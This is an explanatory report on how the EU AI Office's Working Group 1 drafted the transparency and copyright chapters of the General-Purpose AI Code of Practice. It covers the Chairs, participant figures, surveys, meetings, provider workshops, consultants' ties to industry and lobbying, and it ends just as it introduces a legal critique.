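# How Working Group 1 drafted the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

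## The task, the drafters and the participants

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that AI companies can use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many different systems. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises the providers of these models, organised the drafting and split the work among four working groups. Working Group 1 wrote the rules on transparency and copyright, which are for providers of all general-purpose models. The other three groups wrote rules only for the most capable models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk".

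The work began in July 2024 with a public call for participants and ended on 10 July 2025 with the final text. Most of the published figures cover all four working groups together, so less information is available about Working Group 1 than about the process as a whole.

### What the law asked for

The Code's subject matter comes from Article 53 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 53* page carries the official wording, which gives four duties to every provider, meaning a company or body that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market:

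- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting rights reservations, the statements by which authors, publishers and other rightsholders keep their works out of text and data mining;
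- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

Two annexes list the minimum contents of the documentation, but there is no such list for copyright. Providers must use "state-of-the-art technologies" to detect a rights reservation, but the article does not define these technologies or set out what else a copyright policy should contain. Working Group 1's job was to fill such gaps. Although the training summary was on the group's list of topics, the AI Office wrote the template for it separately.

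The Act contains so little detail because its negotiators disagreed. *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (Zenner and Kutterer, 2024) describes the end of the negotiations, in which Zenner took part as a European Parliament adviser. France, Germany and Italy feared that early rules for the underlying models would hold back European start-ups, while Parliament wanted a full legal framework. They compromised by putting general duties in the law and leaving the detail to codes and technical standards. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible at the time, borrowed the idea from the EU's code on disinformation.

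Article 56 put the compromise into practice by requiring the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reprints the text in full. The AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up", while civil society, industry, academia and independent experts "may support the process". This wording gives providers a stronger basis for taking part than the other groups, and the AI Office cited Article 56 when it promised providers separate workshops with the drafters.

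Article 56 also set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, three months before the duties began to apply. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules instead, so even providers that disliked the idea of a code had some reason to help write it.

### What a signature proves

A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but under Article 53 only European harmonised standards give the stronger "presumption of conformity". These are technical standards that the official European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and they take far longer to produce than the Code. In the preamble to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, signatories already recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

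The wording of Article 53 does not support a presumption of compliance for signatories, although MediaLaws credits them with one. Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is more accurate in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. She expected the Code to have effects similar to a presumption, though it could not legally be called one.

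Providers that sign the Code mostly gain an easier relationship with their supervisor, the AI Office. In the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office treated a signature as a signal of intent to adhere to the Code and offered "streamlined compliance" in return. Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* explains that the AI Office mainly checks whether signatories keep to the Code, while other companies must demonstrate comprehensively how their models meet the law. However, following the Code does not amount to complying with EU copyright law in general, which remains a matter for the member states' own statutes.

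The Code also needed official backing before anyone could rely on it. The Commission published a favourable assessment and announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties took effect. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also backed the text.

### From a closed plan to an open call

Article 56 gave the AI Office considerable freedom over whom to involve, and the office seems to have first planned a much narrower process than the one it eventually ran. Caroli's CSIS analysis describes a process "behind closed doors" that the AI Office opened up after public and political pressure. Accounts from the time fit this. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?* mentions reports that the Commission would leave the drafting to industry and a consulting firm it had yet to name. A group of members of the European Parliament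 (MEPs), including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's drafters, then wrote to object. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they warned that involving only providers at first would let those companies "define concrete practices on their own terms".

Breton replied that participation would be by open call, Bertuzzi (2024) reported on 11 July in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help*. The call came out less than three weeks later. All of this comes from critics and journalists, not the AI Office, so it is hard to know how settled the closed plan was. But Breton was directly answering the MEPs when he promised an open call, and Caroli's version is probably broadly right.

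The European AI Office opened its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) on 30 July 2024 and took applications until 25 August. The call's conditions varied with the type of applicant. Model providers, downstream providers and industry associations had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society and rightsholder organisations needed an actual presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that they represented a wider group. A publisher that spoke only for itself was to work through an association. Academics and independent experts needed relevant expertise but no link to the EU, and they took part as individuals. All participants were unpaid and could join as many working groups as they liked.

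On the same day, the AI Office launched a public consultation on what the Code should contain. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholder Engagement in Drafting AI Act Implementing Rules* (2024) gives the original deadline as 10 September; the AI Office later extended it to 18 September. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) reports almost 430 submissions from model providers, rightsholders, academics and most other interested groups. That total covers the whole Code, not just Working Group 1. The submissions were to form the basis of the first draft, and the AI Office also wanted them for its training-data summary template.

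On 30 September, twelve days after the consultation closed, the AI Office held the kick-off meeting of the Plenary, its name for the full group of admitted participants. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended, all online.

### The Chairs

Thirteen independent experts, the Chairs and vice-chairs (here "the Chairs"), drafted the Code, and participants commented on it. The AI Office chose the Chairs from the academics and experts who had volunteered. Officially, their main task was to synthesise what others submitted and to moderate discussion, but Zenner and Kutterer correctly predicted before the appointments that they would be the "de facto pen holders".

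IEU Monitoring (2024) reprints the Commission's notice introducing them. Working Group 1 had four Chairs, in two pairs:

| Subject | Co-Chair | Vice-chair |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Nuria Oliver, director of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation, Spain | Rishi Bommasani, Stanford University, United States |
| Copyright | Alexander Peukert, law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, Germany | Céline Castets-Renard, law professor at the University of Ottawa, Canada |

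Oliver and Bommasani are AI researchers, while Peukert and Castets-Renard are lawyers. Working Group 1 was the only working group with two Co-Chairs. In effect it was two small drafting teams, and its work became two separate chapters.

The AI Office selected Chairs for their expertise, ability to do the job and independence, and also sought geographical diversity and gender balance. Independence meant having no financial or other interest that could affect a Chair's impartiality. Candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interests, and the AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed. The role was unpaid and required a weekly time commitment and periods of intensive work. Peukert went further than the call required by keeping a public record of meetings held outside the official sessions. This record, Goethe University's *List of meetings held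 by Professor Peukert*, names the companies, rightsholders and governments at those meetings.

The call had also provided for one Chair with a central coordinating role, to keep the four groups' texts consistent. The Commission's notice does not name anyone to that role.

Some people objected that the Chairs were not European enough. MediaLaws reports a debate over foreign influence on EU rule-making, and argues that the drafters' accountability was open to question without clear institutional ties to the EU. The notice lists an EU member state as the country for ten of the thirteen, but seven of the thirteen held posts at universities in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that three MEPs had raised questions about the leaders' international expertise, though it is not clear whether they wanted more of it or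 less.

A month before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer had argued for choosing on merit. They said that many leading AI safety experts work outside the EU, and that well-known international names would make it easier for non-EU companies to accept the result. They also wanted strong EU representation. Their argument from scarcity is a good one for the groups on systemic risk, where the field is young and small, but much weaker for copyright, since Europe has plenty of specialists in European copyright law. The objection is also weaker for Working Group 1, because both of its Co-Chairs worked in the EU and the notice lists Castets-Renard under France, despite her post in Ottawa. Of the four, only Bommasani had neither an EU nationality in the notice nor an EU employer.

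### Who took part, and how many

Caroli's CSIS analysis gives the only breakdown by type of participant. Of the roughly 1,000 stakeholders at the kick-off, it reports that more than two-thirds were academics and individual experts, 21% were from industry and 4% were model providers. That leaves at most about 12% for everyone else, including civil society and rightsholder organisations, or about 8% if the industry figure excludes model providers.

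The AI Office's publications neither confirm nor contradict these shares. Its kick-off announcement lists the categories without numbers, as does the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page of March 2025, which mentions only "a high number of professional organisations". Caroli's figures are plausible, because an individual academic could qualify much more easily than a single rightsholder. But they are a poor guide to influence. An association that speaks for thousands of authors counts the same as a lone researcher, and the 4% had workshops with the Chairs that nobody else could attend. The figures also cover the whole process, and Working Group 1 may have had a quite different mix of participants, since copyright was the topic that mattered most to rightsholders.

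The totals also need some care because they don't all count the same thing. The European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest* (2024) reported almost 1,000 applications in early September, before the AI Office had finished checking eligibility. The kick-off figure, also nearly 1,000, is for attendance. By March 2025 the Commission was using both "nearly 1000" and "more than 1000" on the same page. In a closing message, which the picture-industry association CEPIC published as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office thanked "1400+ stakeholders involved in the drafting process".

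The AI Office did not explain whom the figure of 1,400 includes. It may cover people who joined late, or the observers from other public bodies. Adding the almost 430 consultation responses to the nearly 1,000 participants also gives about 1,400, but many organisations must have both responded and taken part, and there is no sign that the AI Office counted this way. The safest reading is that about 1,000 people and organisations signed up at the start, and that 1,400 is a looser count of everyone involved at some point.

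The only figure for Working Group 1 alone is a MediaLaws estimate that each of the four groups had about 300 participants. That makes 1,200 places, which is consistent with a Plenary of 1,000 people if some joined several groups. It is too few for 1,400 people who each joined at least one group, so either the estimate is low or the larger total includes people outside the groups. Because the estimate is the same for all four groups, it also cannot show whether copyright attracted more participants than the other topics.

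The Chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by almost ten weeks. The main public dates were:

- 30 September 2024: kick-off plenary
- 14 November 2024: first draft
- 19 December 2024: second draft
- 11 March 2025: third draft
- 10 July 2025: final text

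## Working-group meetings and written comments

The Chairs published three drafts before the final text, and each draft opened a new round of comments. A round had five steps, though the order of the middle ones varied:

1. The AI Office published the draft and sent participants an online survey about it.
2. Each working group met its Chairs online.
3. The Chairs met model providers and member-state representatives separately.
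4. The whole Plenary met online and heard a summary of the working groups' discussions.
5. The Chairs rewrote the text.

Participants could suggest wording, but only the Chairs wrote the text. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs credit the AI Office with organisational support and legal advice.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
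|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 |
| Working groups met | 18–21 November | 13–17 January | week of 17 March |
| Summary plenary | 22 November | 27 January | 28 March |
| Written comments closed | 28 November, noon | 15 January, noon | 30 March, end of day |
| Days to comment | 14 | 27 | 19 |
| Days from deadline to next text | 21 | 55 | 102 |

In the first and third rounds, the summary plenary took place before written comments closed, so participants could hear what people had said in the meetings but not a full account of the written comments.

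### Inside a meeting

The groups met on Webex, a video-conferencing service. MediaLaws reports that ten people, selected beforehand, could speak at each meeting. Everyone else could submit questions through Slido, an online Q&A tool, and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

The most detailed description of the meetings comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, and the German group LobbyControl. Their sources said that the AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions and sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Dinah van der Geest of the fundamental rights organisation Article 19 said participants could only react to speakers with emojis.

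The European Commission describes the meetings more favourably. According to its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), participants in the November meetings could give verbal feedback, ask the Chairs questions and answer the Chairs' questions in live polls. The two descriptions are compatible if the verbal feedback came from the preselected speakers. Some such system was probably unavoidable with hundreds of people in a call. But voting on questions favours widely shared concerns, so a narrow technical point about music licensing, for example, would have been unlikely to reach the top ten.

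Working Group 1 met twice in January, to discuss transparency on Tuesday the 14th and copyright on Friday the 17th. The other three groups met once each.

The best public accounts of Working Group 1's meetings are by COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and users' rights. Its *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) reports that providers and civil society groups objected at the November meeting to a measure on copyright infringement by downstream systems. They argued that the AI Act requires only model providers to have a copyright policy. Some participants added that open-source projects often lack a stable group of maintainers to keep such a policy going. Rightsholders and other civil society groups criticised the draft's reliance on robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid. Many authors cannot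 use this file because they do not control the websites where their work appears.

COMMUNIA had a speaking slot at the January meeting. *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (COMMUNIA, 2025) reports that rightsholders, providers and civil society groups there were unusually united in questioning whether one measure was compatible with EU copyright law, though for opposite reasons. Under the measure, providers would make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to have lawful access to the works they mined. Rightsholders thought this was weaker than existing law, which allows text and data mining only of lawfully accessible works. Others feared it would narrow the exception that permits mining.

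The chair also answered the criticism of robots.txt, saying that it was the only technical solution in large-scale use and so the only one providers could fully commit to. COMMUNIA was not persuaded, but its accounts suggest that the meetings were more than a formality, since participants heard one another's objections and at least some of the Chairs' reasoning. The survey gave them neither, because the AI Office kept the answers confidential.

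### The surveys

For the first draft, the AI Office used one survey for all four groups. Participants gave each measure one of four ratings, from "removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could also explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a key performance indicator, a metric for checking whether a signatory had done what it promised.

The European Commission's blank form has 55 text boxes for Working Group 1's section, each holding up to 2,000 characters. A participant who filled them all to the limit would have written roughly 18,000 words about nine pages of draft. The boxes on identifying and assessing systemic risks hold only 500 characters each, so participants had much more room to comment on transparency and copyright.

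The AI Office also included questions on the form for model providers only. It asked which facts about a model would be most burdensome to document, which ones providers already published, and which they would prefer to keep private. These questions were sensible because only the providers knew the answers, but they also gave providers a chance other participants lacked to influence the transparency rules.

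For the second draft, the AI Office split the survey into a general form and separate forms for the working groups. COMMUNIA's completed response, *WG 1* (2025), shows Working Group 1's form. Participants could rate each of the 15 items that providers would have to document, and the text boxes now allowed 3,000 characters. The AI Office asked them which items would impose unnecessary costs on providers and which fell short of the goals of transparency. COMMUNIA skipped the transparency questions and commented only on copyright.

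Each stakeholder could submit one answer per form. Each organisation's single point of contact had to collect the views of colleagues in the different groups. The forms did not cover the public summary of training content. COMMUNIA complained in the first round that nobody could properly assess the draft's transparency measures without seeing the AI Office's template for that summary.

### A deadline before the meeting

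The AI Office had promised participants two weeks for written comments, and all three comment periods lasted at least that long. The second was the longest, at 27 days, but it ran over Christmas and New Year.

A more serious problem with the January timetable was that written comments on the second draft were due at noon on Wednesday 15 January, the day after the transparency meeting and two days before the copyright meeting. In November, participants had at least a week between their group's meeting and the deadline.

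The AI Office seems to have left the survey open for some hours after noon. COMMUNIA's response is time-stamped 19:55 that day, and a response from the app industry association ACT on the European Commission's general form is time-stamped 16:50. But there is no sign of a formal extension, and neither time stamp shows that the survey was still open on 17 January. The 31 January deadline on the Commission's page about the process was for comments on the training-data summary template. Participants therefore most likely had to finish their written comments on copyright before they heard the Chairs discuss it.

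### What the Chairs could do with the comments

The Chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft across all four working groups. They published the second draft 21 days after the deadline for comments. The thirteen unpaid experts therefore had to handle an average of about 17 submissions a day, including weekends, while also rewriting the text. Outside consultants helped to summarise the comments.

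The Chairs were open about the lack of time. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they attributed the absence of detailed proposals to "insufficient time". In the second draft, they wrote that they had focused on clarifications, essential details and proportionality, including lighter duties for smaller companies. If a passage had not changed, they warned, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". A participant whose comment had no effect therefore could not tell whether the Chairs had rejected it or had not yet addressed it.

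In the same statement, the Chairs called the feedback "extremely helpful, resulting in substantial changes". This seems somewhat inconsistent with a focus on clarifications, but COMMUNIA's reaction supports it. COMMUNIA had strongly criticised parts of the first draft and found the second better in many respects. The Chairs most likely acted on many comments but did not have time to work through all of them. They had nearly eight weeks after the second round, which should have made it much easier to read the comments thoroughly.

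In its closing message, which CEPIC published, the AI Office reported more than 1,600 responses across the three drafts and 18 working-group meetings and plenaries. Both totals cover the whole process, and the message has no separate figures for Working Group 1.

A partial breakdown appears in a request for documents that the researcher Mateus Carvalho made through AsktheEU, a website for requests to EU institutions. Carvalho's approximate counts follow a list of files that the Commission had provided:

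| Form | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single form for all groups | 354 | – | – |
| General form | – | 229 | 158 |
| Working Group 2 form | – | 150 | 107 |

These add up to 998. Most of the other 600 or so responses presumably came through the remaining groups' forms, including Working Group 1's, but Carvalho was mainly interested in the safety rules, and the request does not break them down by group. Because an organisation could fill in several forms in each round, the number of respondents must have been far lower than 1,600. Responses on the general form and on Working Group 2's form each fell by about 30% between the second and third drafts, perhaps because the window was shorter or people were tired. Working Group 1's numbers could have changed differently.

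### Complaints about notice and access

Some participants found the process rushed. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that people had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the draft they wanted to discuss. The third draft came about three weeks later than the AI Office had planned, and participants said it arrived without warning. The European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations, complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that the "rushed procedure" was "highly inappropriate".

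The complaint about speaking slots is the strongest of these, because nobody can sensibly decide whether to speak about a text they have not read. The complaint about short deadlines is stronger for some participants than for others. Working Group 1's rules took up nine pages in the first draft and fifteen in the second, which is manageable in two weeks for someone following only that group. Organisations following all four groups had far more to read, and many civil society groups had only one or two people for the whole process. MediaLaws adds that the schedule was hardest on people who could not spend full working days on it, such as single mothers and some disabled people.

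The writers' council also objected that participants did not know who else was taking part. Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She began writing down the names she saw on screen and looking them up afterwards to find possible allies. Allies were especially useful in meetings where votes decided which questions the Chairs answered, because people who could coordinate had a better chance of getting their questions voted to the top.

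A privacy concern might explain the AI Office's caution, but the European Commission later published the minutes of working-group meetings and a participant list for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

Much of this criticism comes from a single investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which relied partly on anonymous interviews. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) calls the procedures "flawed", but mainly directs readers to the investigation's findings, to which the council's staff had contributed. Euronews (2025) covered the same findings, so neither source confirms them independently. However, the complaints about the timetable fit the published dates, and MediaLaws describes the meetings similarly.

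Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the numbers in the Plenary, but not about access, since developers also had their own workshops with the Chairs.

### A late workshop and a withdrawal

Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own, and they got one on 24 March 2025. The Chairs' plan for extra workshops, for civil society and for downstream companies, appears in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). BEUC, the European consumer organisation, which had taken part in the process since September 2024, thanks the organisers for the civil society workshop in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). Van der Geest also criticises the workshop.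 MediaLaws is therefore wrong that the AI Office never invited civil society organisations to such a meeting, though this seems to be true of the first two rounds.

The workshop came six days before the last deadline for written comments, in the same week as the fourth round of provider workshops. Van der Geest said the organisers told civil society groups that only minor changes were still possible, and took this as a sign that their input was "secondary at best". BEUC also accepted that there was little room for substantial changes by then, but it praised the Chairs' "openness and constructive approach" throughout. It still found significant shortcomings for consumers in the third draft. BEUC's praise doesn't really contradict Article 19's criticism, because the Chairs could listen well in a process that brought some people in too late.

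The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April 2025, three days after the final comment window closed. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* attributes the departure to the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence". The organisation was especially worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation, which the groups on systemic risk mostly handled, so its departure is weaker evidence about Working Group 1 than about the process as a whole.

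Other critics stayed, with mixed feelings. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might make the Code's minimum requirements even weaker.

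## Provider workshops, the AI Office and the closed final months

Model providers first met the Chairs on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft and almost four weeks before the working groups' first meetings. Three more rounds of these closed workshops followed, one for each draft. The AI Office's reason, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024), was that providers are the Code's main addressees under Article 56 and so should be able to discuss it directly with the Chairs as well as in the working groups.

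### Inside the provider workshops

The first workshop was to have a joint opening, then one session on systemic risk and another on Working Group 1's subjects, transparency and copyright. The Chairs were to lead with guiding questions, which they could base on the providers' answers to the summer's public consultation. Other respondents got no such follow-up before the draft appeared.

The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. To make up for this, the AI Office promised to write high-level minutes and share them with the whole Plenary. However, anonymous sources told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that participants did not receive any. The Commission could have settled the matter by pointing to the minutes, but its reported reply to the investigation does not mention them. Under the rule, even good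 minutes would not have shown which company asked for what, but rightsholders could still have learned from them which arguments they needed to answer.

Providers also benefited from the timetable in the second round. Written comments closed on 15 January 2025, Working Group 1 discussed copyright on the 17th, and the provider workshops followed in the week of the 20th, so providers could respond in person to what they had heard in the copyright meeting. For most other participants, the only event left in that round was the summary plenary on 27 January.

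The AI Office seems to have invited a little over 30 organisations, since Corporate Europe Observatory counts fifteen US companies on the reported list and says they made up nearly half of it. The US companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the European ones included Mistral AI from France and SiloAI from Finland. The total roughly fits Caroli's estimate that providers made up 4% of the participants. The list covers invitations for all four working groups, so it doesn't show who attended Working Group 1's session. About 350 other organisations in the process had no access to the workshops.

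Google thought the imbalance ran the other way. In a private meeting with the Commission, in the same month as the third round of provider workshops, it complained about being outnumbered.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had an advantage, telling Euronews that there was no "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part equally and "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The claim that everyone took part equally and through the same channels is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's announcement, which offered providers workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

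Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave a better defence, calling the arrangement a possible compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not oblige it to do, and gave providers direct access in return. This defence is fairly convincing for transparency, where the Chairs needed to know what providers could document and at what cost. It is less convincing for copyright, where providers and rightsholders are on opposite sides of a dispute over the same works, and only the providers had a guaranteed series of meetings with the Chairs. Peukert's public list shows that he also met rightsholders outside the official sessions, which narrows the gap, but those meetings depended on one Chair's willingness to hold them.

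### What the AI Office did itself

The AI Office described its role as "pivotal". It appointed the Chairs and gave them legal advice, ran the meetings, published the drafts, collected the comments and recorded the outcomes. At the same time, it was responsible for three documents outside the Code: a set of questions and answers, guidelines on the scope of the rules, and the template for the public summary of training data.

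The guidelines and the template mattered a great deal to Working Group 1. The guidelines help determine which companies count as providers of general-purpose models and so must follow the transparency and copyright rules. The template covers one of the four duties in Article 53, the most important one for many authors. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that without title-by-title information on training data, "we can neither file complaints nor check if opt-outs are respected".

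Participants had much less say over the template than over the Code, because they could comment on three full drafts of the Code but only on an outline of the template. The AI Office drew on the 2024 consultation, presented its preliminary ideas to the participants and took comments until 31 January 2025. The European Commission then planned to discuss the template with member-state representatives and the European Parliament, and to adopt it between April and June. Under this plan, participants would finish commenting on the Code's transparency rules before they could see the final template. The split made some legal sense, because the Act makes the AI Office responsible for providing the template. But it meant that the Chairs could not decide how much detail providers must publish about their training data.

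It is less clear how far AI Office staff shaped the wording of the Code. Neither the Commission's description of the process nor Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation contains a statement by a Chair, official or participant that staff wrote or edited Working Group 1's text. Any influence most likely came through the legal advice. The AI Office would later assess whether the Code was adequate, so the Chairs had a strong reason to listen if its lawyers told them that a measure went too far or not far enough. This is an inference from the office's role, and the content of the advice is not public.

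A member of the European Parliament later complained that the Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on their models' energy consumption, while the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The MEP wanted the Commission to amend the transparency chapter, which covers this information. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to clarify that position.

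Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026. *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (European Ombudsman, 2026) shows by its title that the energy problem still needed attention more than a year after the Code was published. The Commission's answer concerns its powers once the Chairs had finished. If it could only accept or reject the whole Code at that point, it had more reason to raise its objections while the Chairs were still writing.

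### The consultants

The Commission also hired three organisations to support the AI Office under an existing framework contract. The French consultancy Wavestone led the group, which also included the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants managed stakeholder relations, handled external communications and prepared meetings by collecting questions. The consultants also reviewed or summarised the written comments for the drafting.

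None of the insiders described the consultants as writing the Code. Summarising comments is still a sensitive job, because a point missing from the summary may never reach the drafter. The Chairs had so little time before the second draft that they probably had to rely on the summaries to some extent.

All three organisations had ties to companies that the Code would cover:

| Organisation | Ties reported by Corporate Europe Observatory |
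|---|---|
| Wavestone | Microsoft selected it in 2023 to help French companies adopt the AI assistant Copilot, and it received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. It also worked with Google Cloud and is a partner of Amazon's cloud business. |
| Intellera | Accenture bought it in April 2024. Accenture calls itself "a key partner" to technology companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. |
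| CEPS | Its corporate members include Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Membership costs €15,000 to €30,000 a year and gives members input on research priorities. |

According to earlier reporting, Wavestone had no general-purpose model providers among its clients. That may be narrowly true, since a firm can help other companies use Microsoft's products without having Microsoft as a client. But such a firm would still have a commercial interest in how well those products sell.

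These ties suggest a possible motive for slanting a summary, but they don't show that anyone did so. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has written on conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties are not automatically a conflict. Demmke also thought that such ties could be problematic for democracy, even if they were legal, and that the important questions were whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked them.

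The answers are not public. Wavestone cited its customers' privacy, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond to the investigators. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) adds that the two campaign groups said the Commission did not answer their follow-up questions either.

The groups announced that they would take the matter to the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* describes their complaint, which focuses on the commercial interests of Wavestone and Intellera. The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that could harm the work, so the groups argued that the Commission should have rejected the consortium. A 2020 case gave them a partial precedent, as the Ombudsman had warned then about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

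No outcome of the complaint appears to have been published. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries that Anjinho had open in spring 2026. They were about the development of AI standards, outside experts who use AI to assess funding bids, and gaps between the AI Act and the Code, including the energy question. None was about the consultants. The Ombudsman may have rejected the complaint, closed it earlier or dealt with it without a formal inquiry, so its absence from the list is little evidence of whether it had merit.

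### From the last comments to the final text

After written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, the Chairs worked on the final version without another open round of comments. Participants waited more than three months for the next public text.

In October 2024 the AI Office expected to present the final Code in April 2025. By March it was planning for May or later. Kroet reported at the end of April that the Commission expected the Code in May or June, while the AI Office told stakeholders by email only that it would come "ahead of August 2025". The Code had not been published by the legal deadline of 2 May.

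Industry also disliked the delay. On the day of publication, the technology industry association CCIA Europe complained of "major delays and missed deadlines" and called the burden on providers disproportionate (CCIA Europe, *AI Act*, 2025).

In late April, while the Chairs were finishing the text, the Commission confirmed that it had received a letter from the US Mission to the EU objecting to the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Code missed its deadline, but drafting was already behind schedule before the letter, as the third draft had come out about three weeks late. There is no public evidence that the letter changed anything in the transparency or copyright chapters.

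The Commission had already signalled it was open to such concerns. At the Paris AI summit in February, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Commissioner Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Companies also lobbied national governments, whose representatives sat on the AI Board and would help assess the Code. Microsoft and Google sent confidential papers to member states, and the employers' federation BusinessEurope sent one on copyright to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI.

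Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the most serious allegation about these months on 30 June, ten days before the Code was published. They wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". If this is right, those companies could ask for changes to wording that rightsholders, civil society and perhaps smaller European providers had not seen.

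Paul Nemitz was well placed to hear about such things, having retired that year from a senior post at the Commission. Amin Oueslati worked on European AI policy at the non-profit The Future Society. But their article is an opinion piece, and they do not name the companies, date the meetings or explain how they knew. They also do not specify which chapters the companies saw, so the article cannot establish that anyone had early access to Working Group 1's text. Regnier's denial of favouritism does not settle the matter, because it came two months earlier and answered different claims. The allegation is plausible, because providers had separate access from the start, but it is unproven.

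Nemitz and Oueslati explain more convincingly why providers had so much leverage at this stage. They argue that some people in the EU had come to judge the Code by whether the large technology companies signed it, which let those companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. They say Meta announced in February that it would not sign. Corporate Europe Observatory reports instead that Meta's chief lobbyist made signing conditional on significant changes, which would have given the company more leverage than a flat refusal. The same investigation quotes a civil society representative as saying that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

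The Commission also had leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that it could give the Code general validity across the EU even if the companies refused to sign, and that non-signatories would still have to comply with the Act. The threat not to sign was therefore mainly political, in that a refusal could embarrass the Commission.

### Did the procedure break EU law?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach*, published on Verfassungsblog on 8 April 2025, that the procedure conflicted with EU law and that the third draft, including parts of its copyright section, required more of providers than the Act does.

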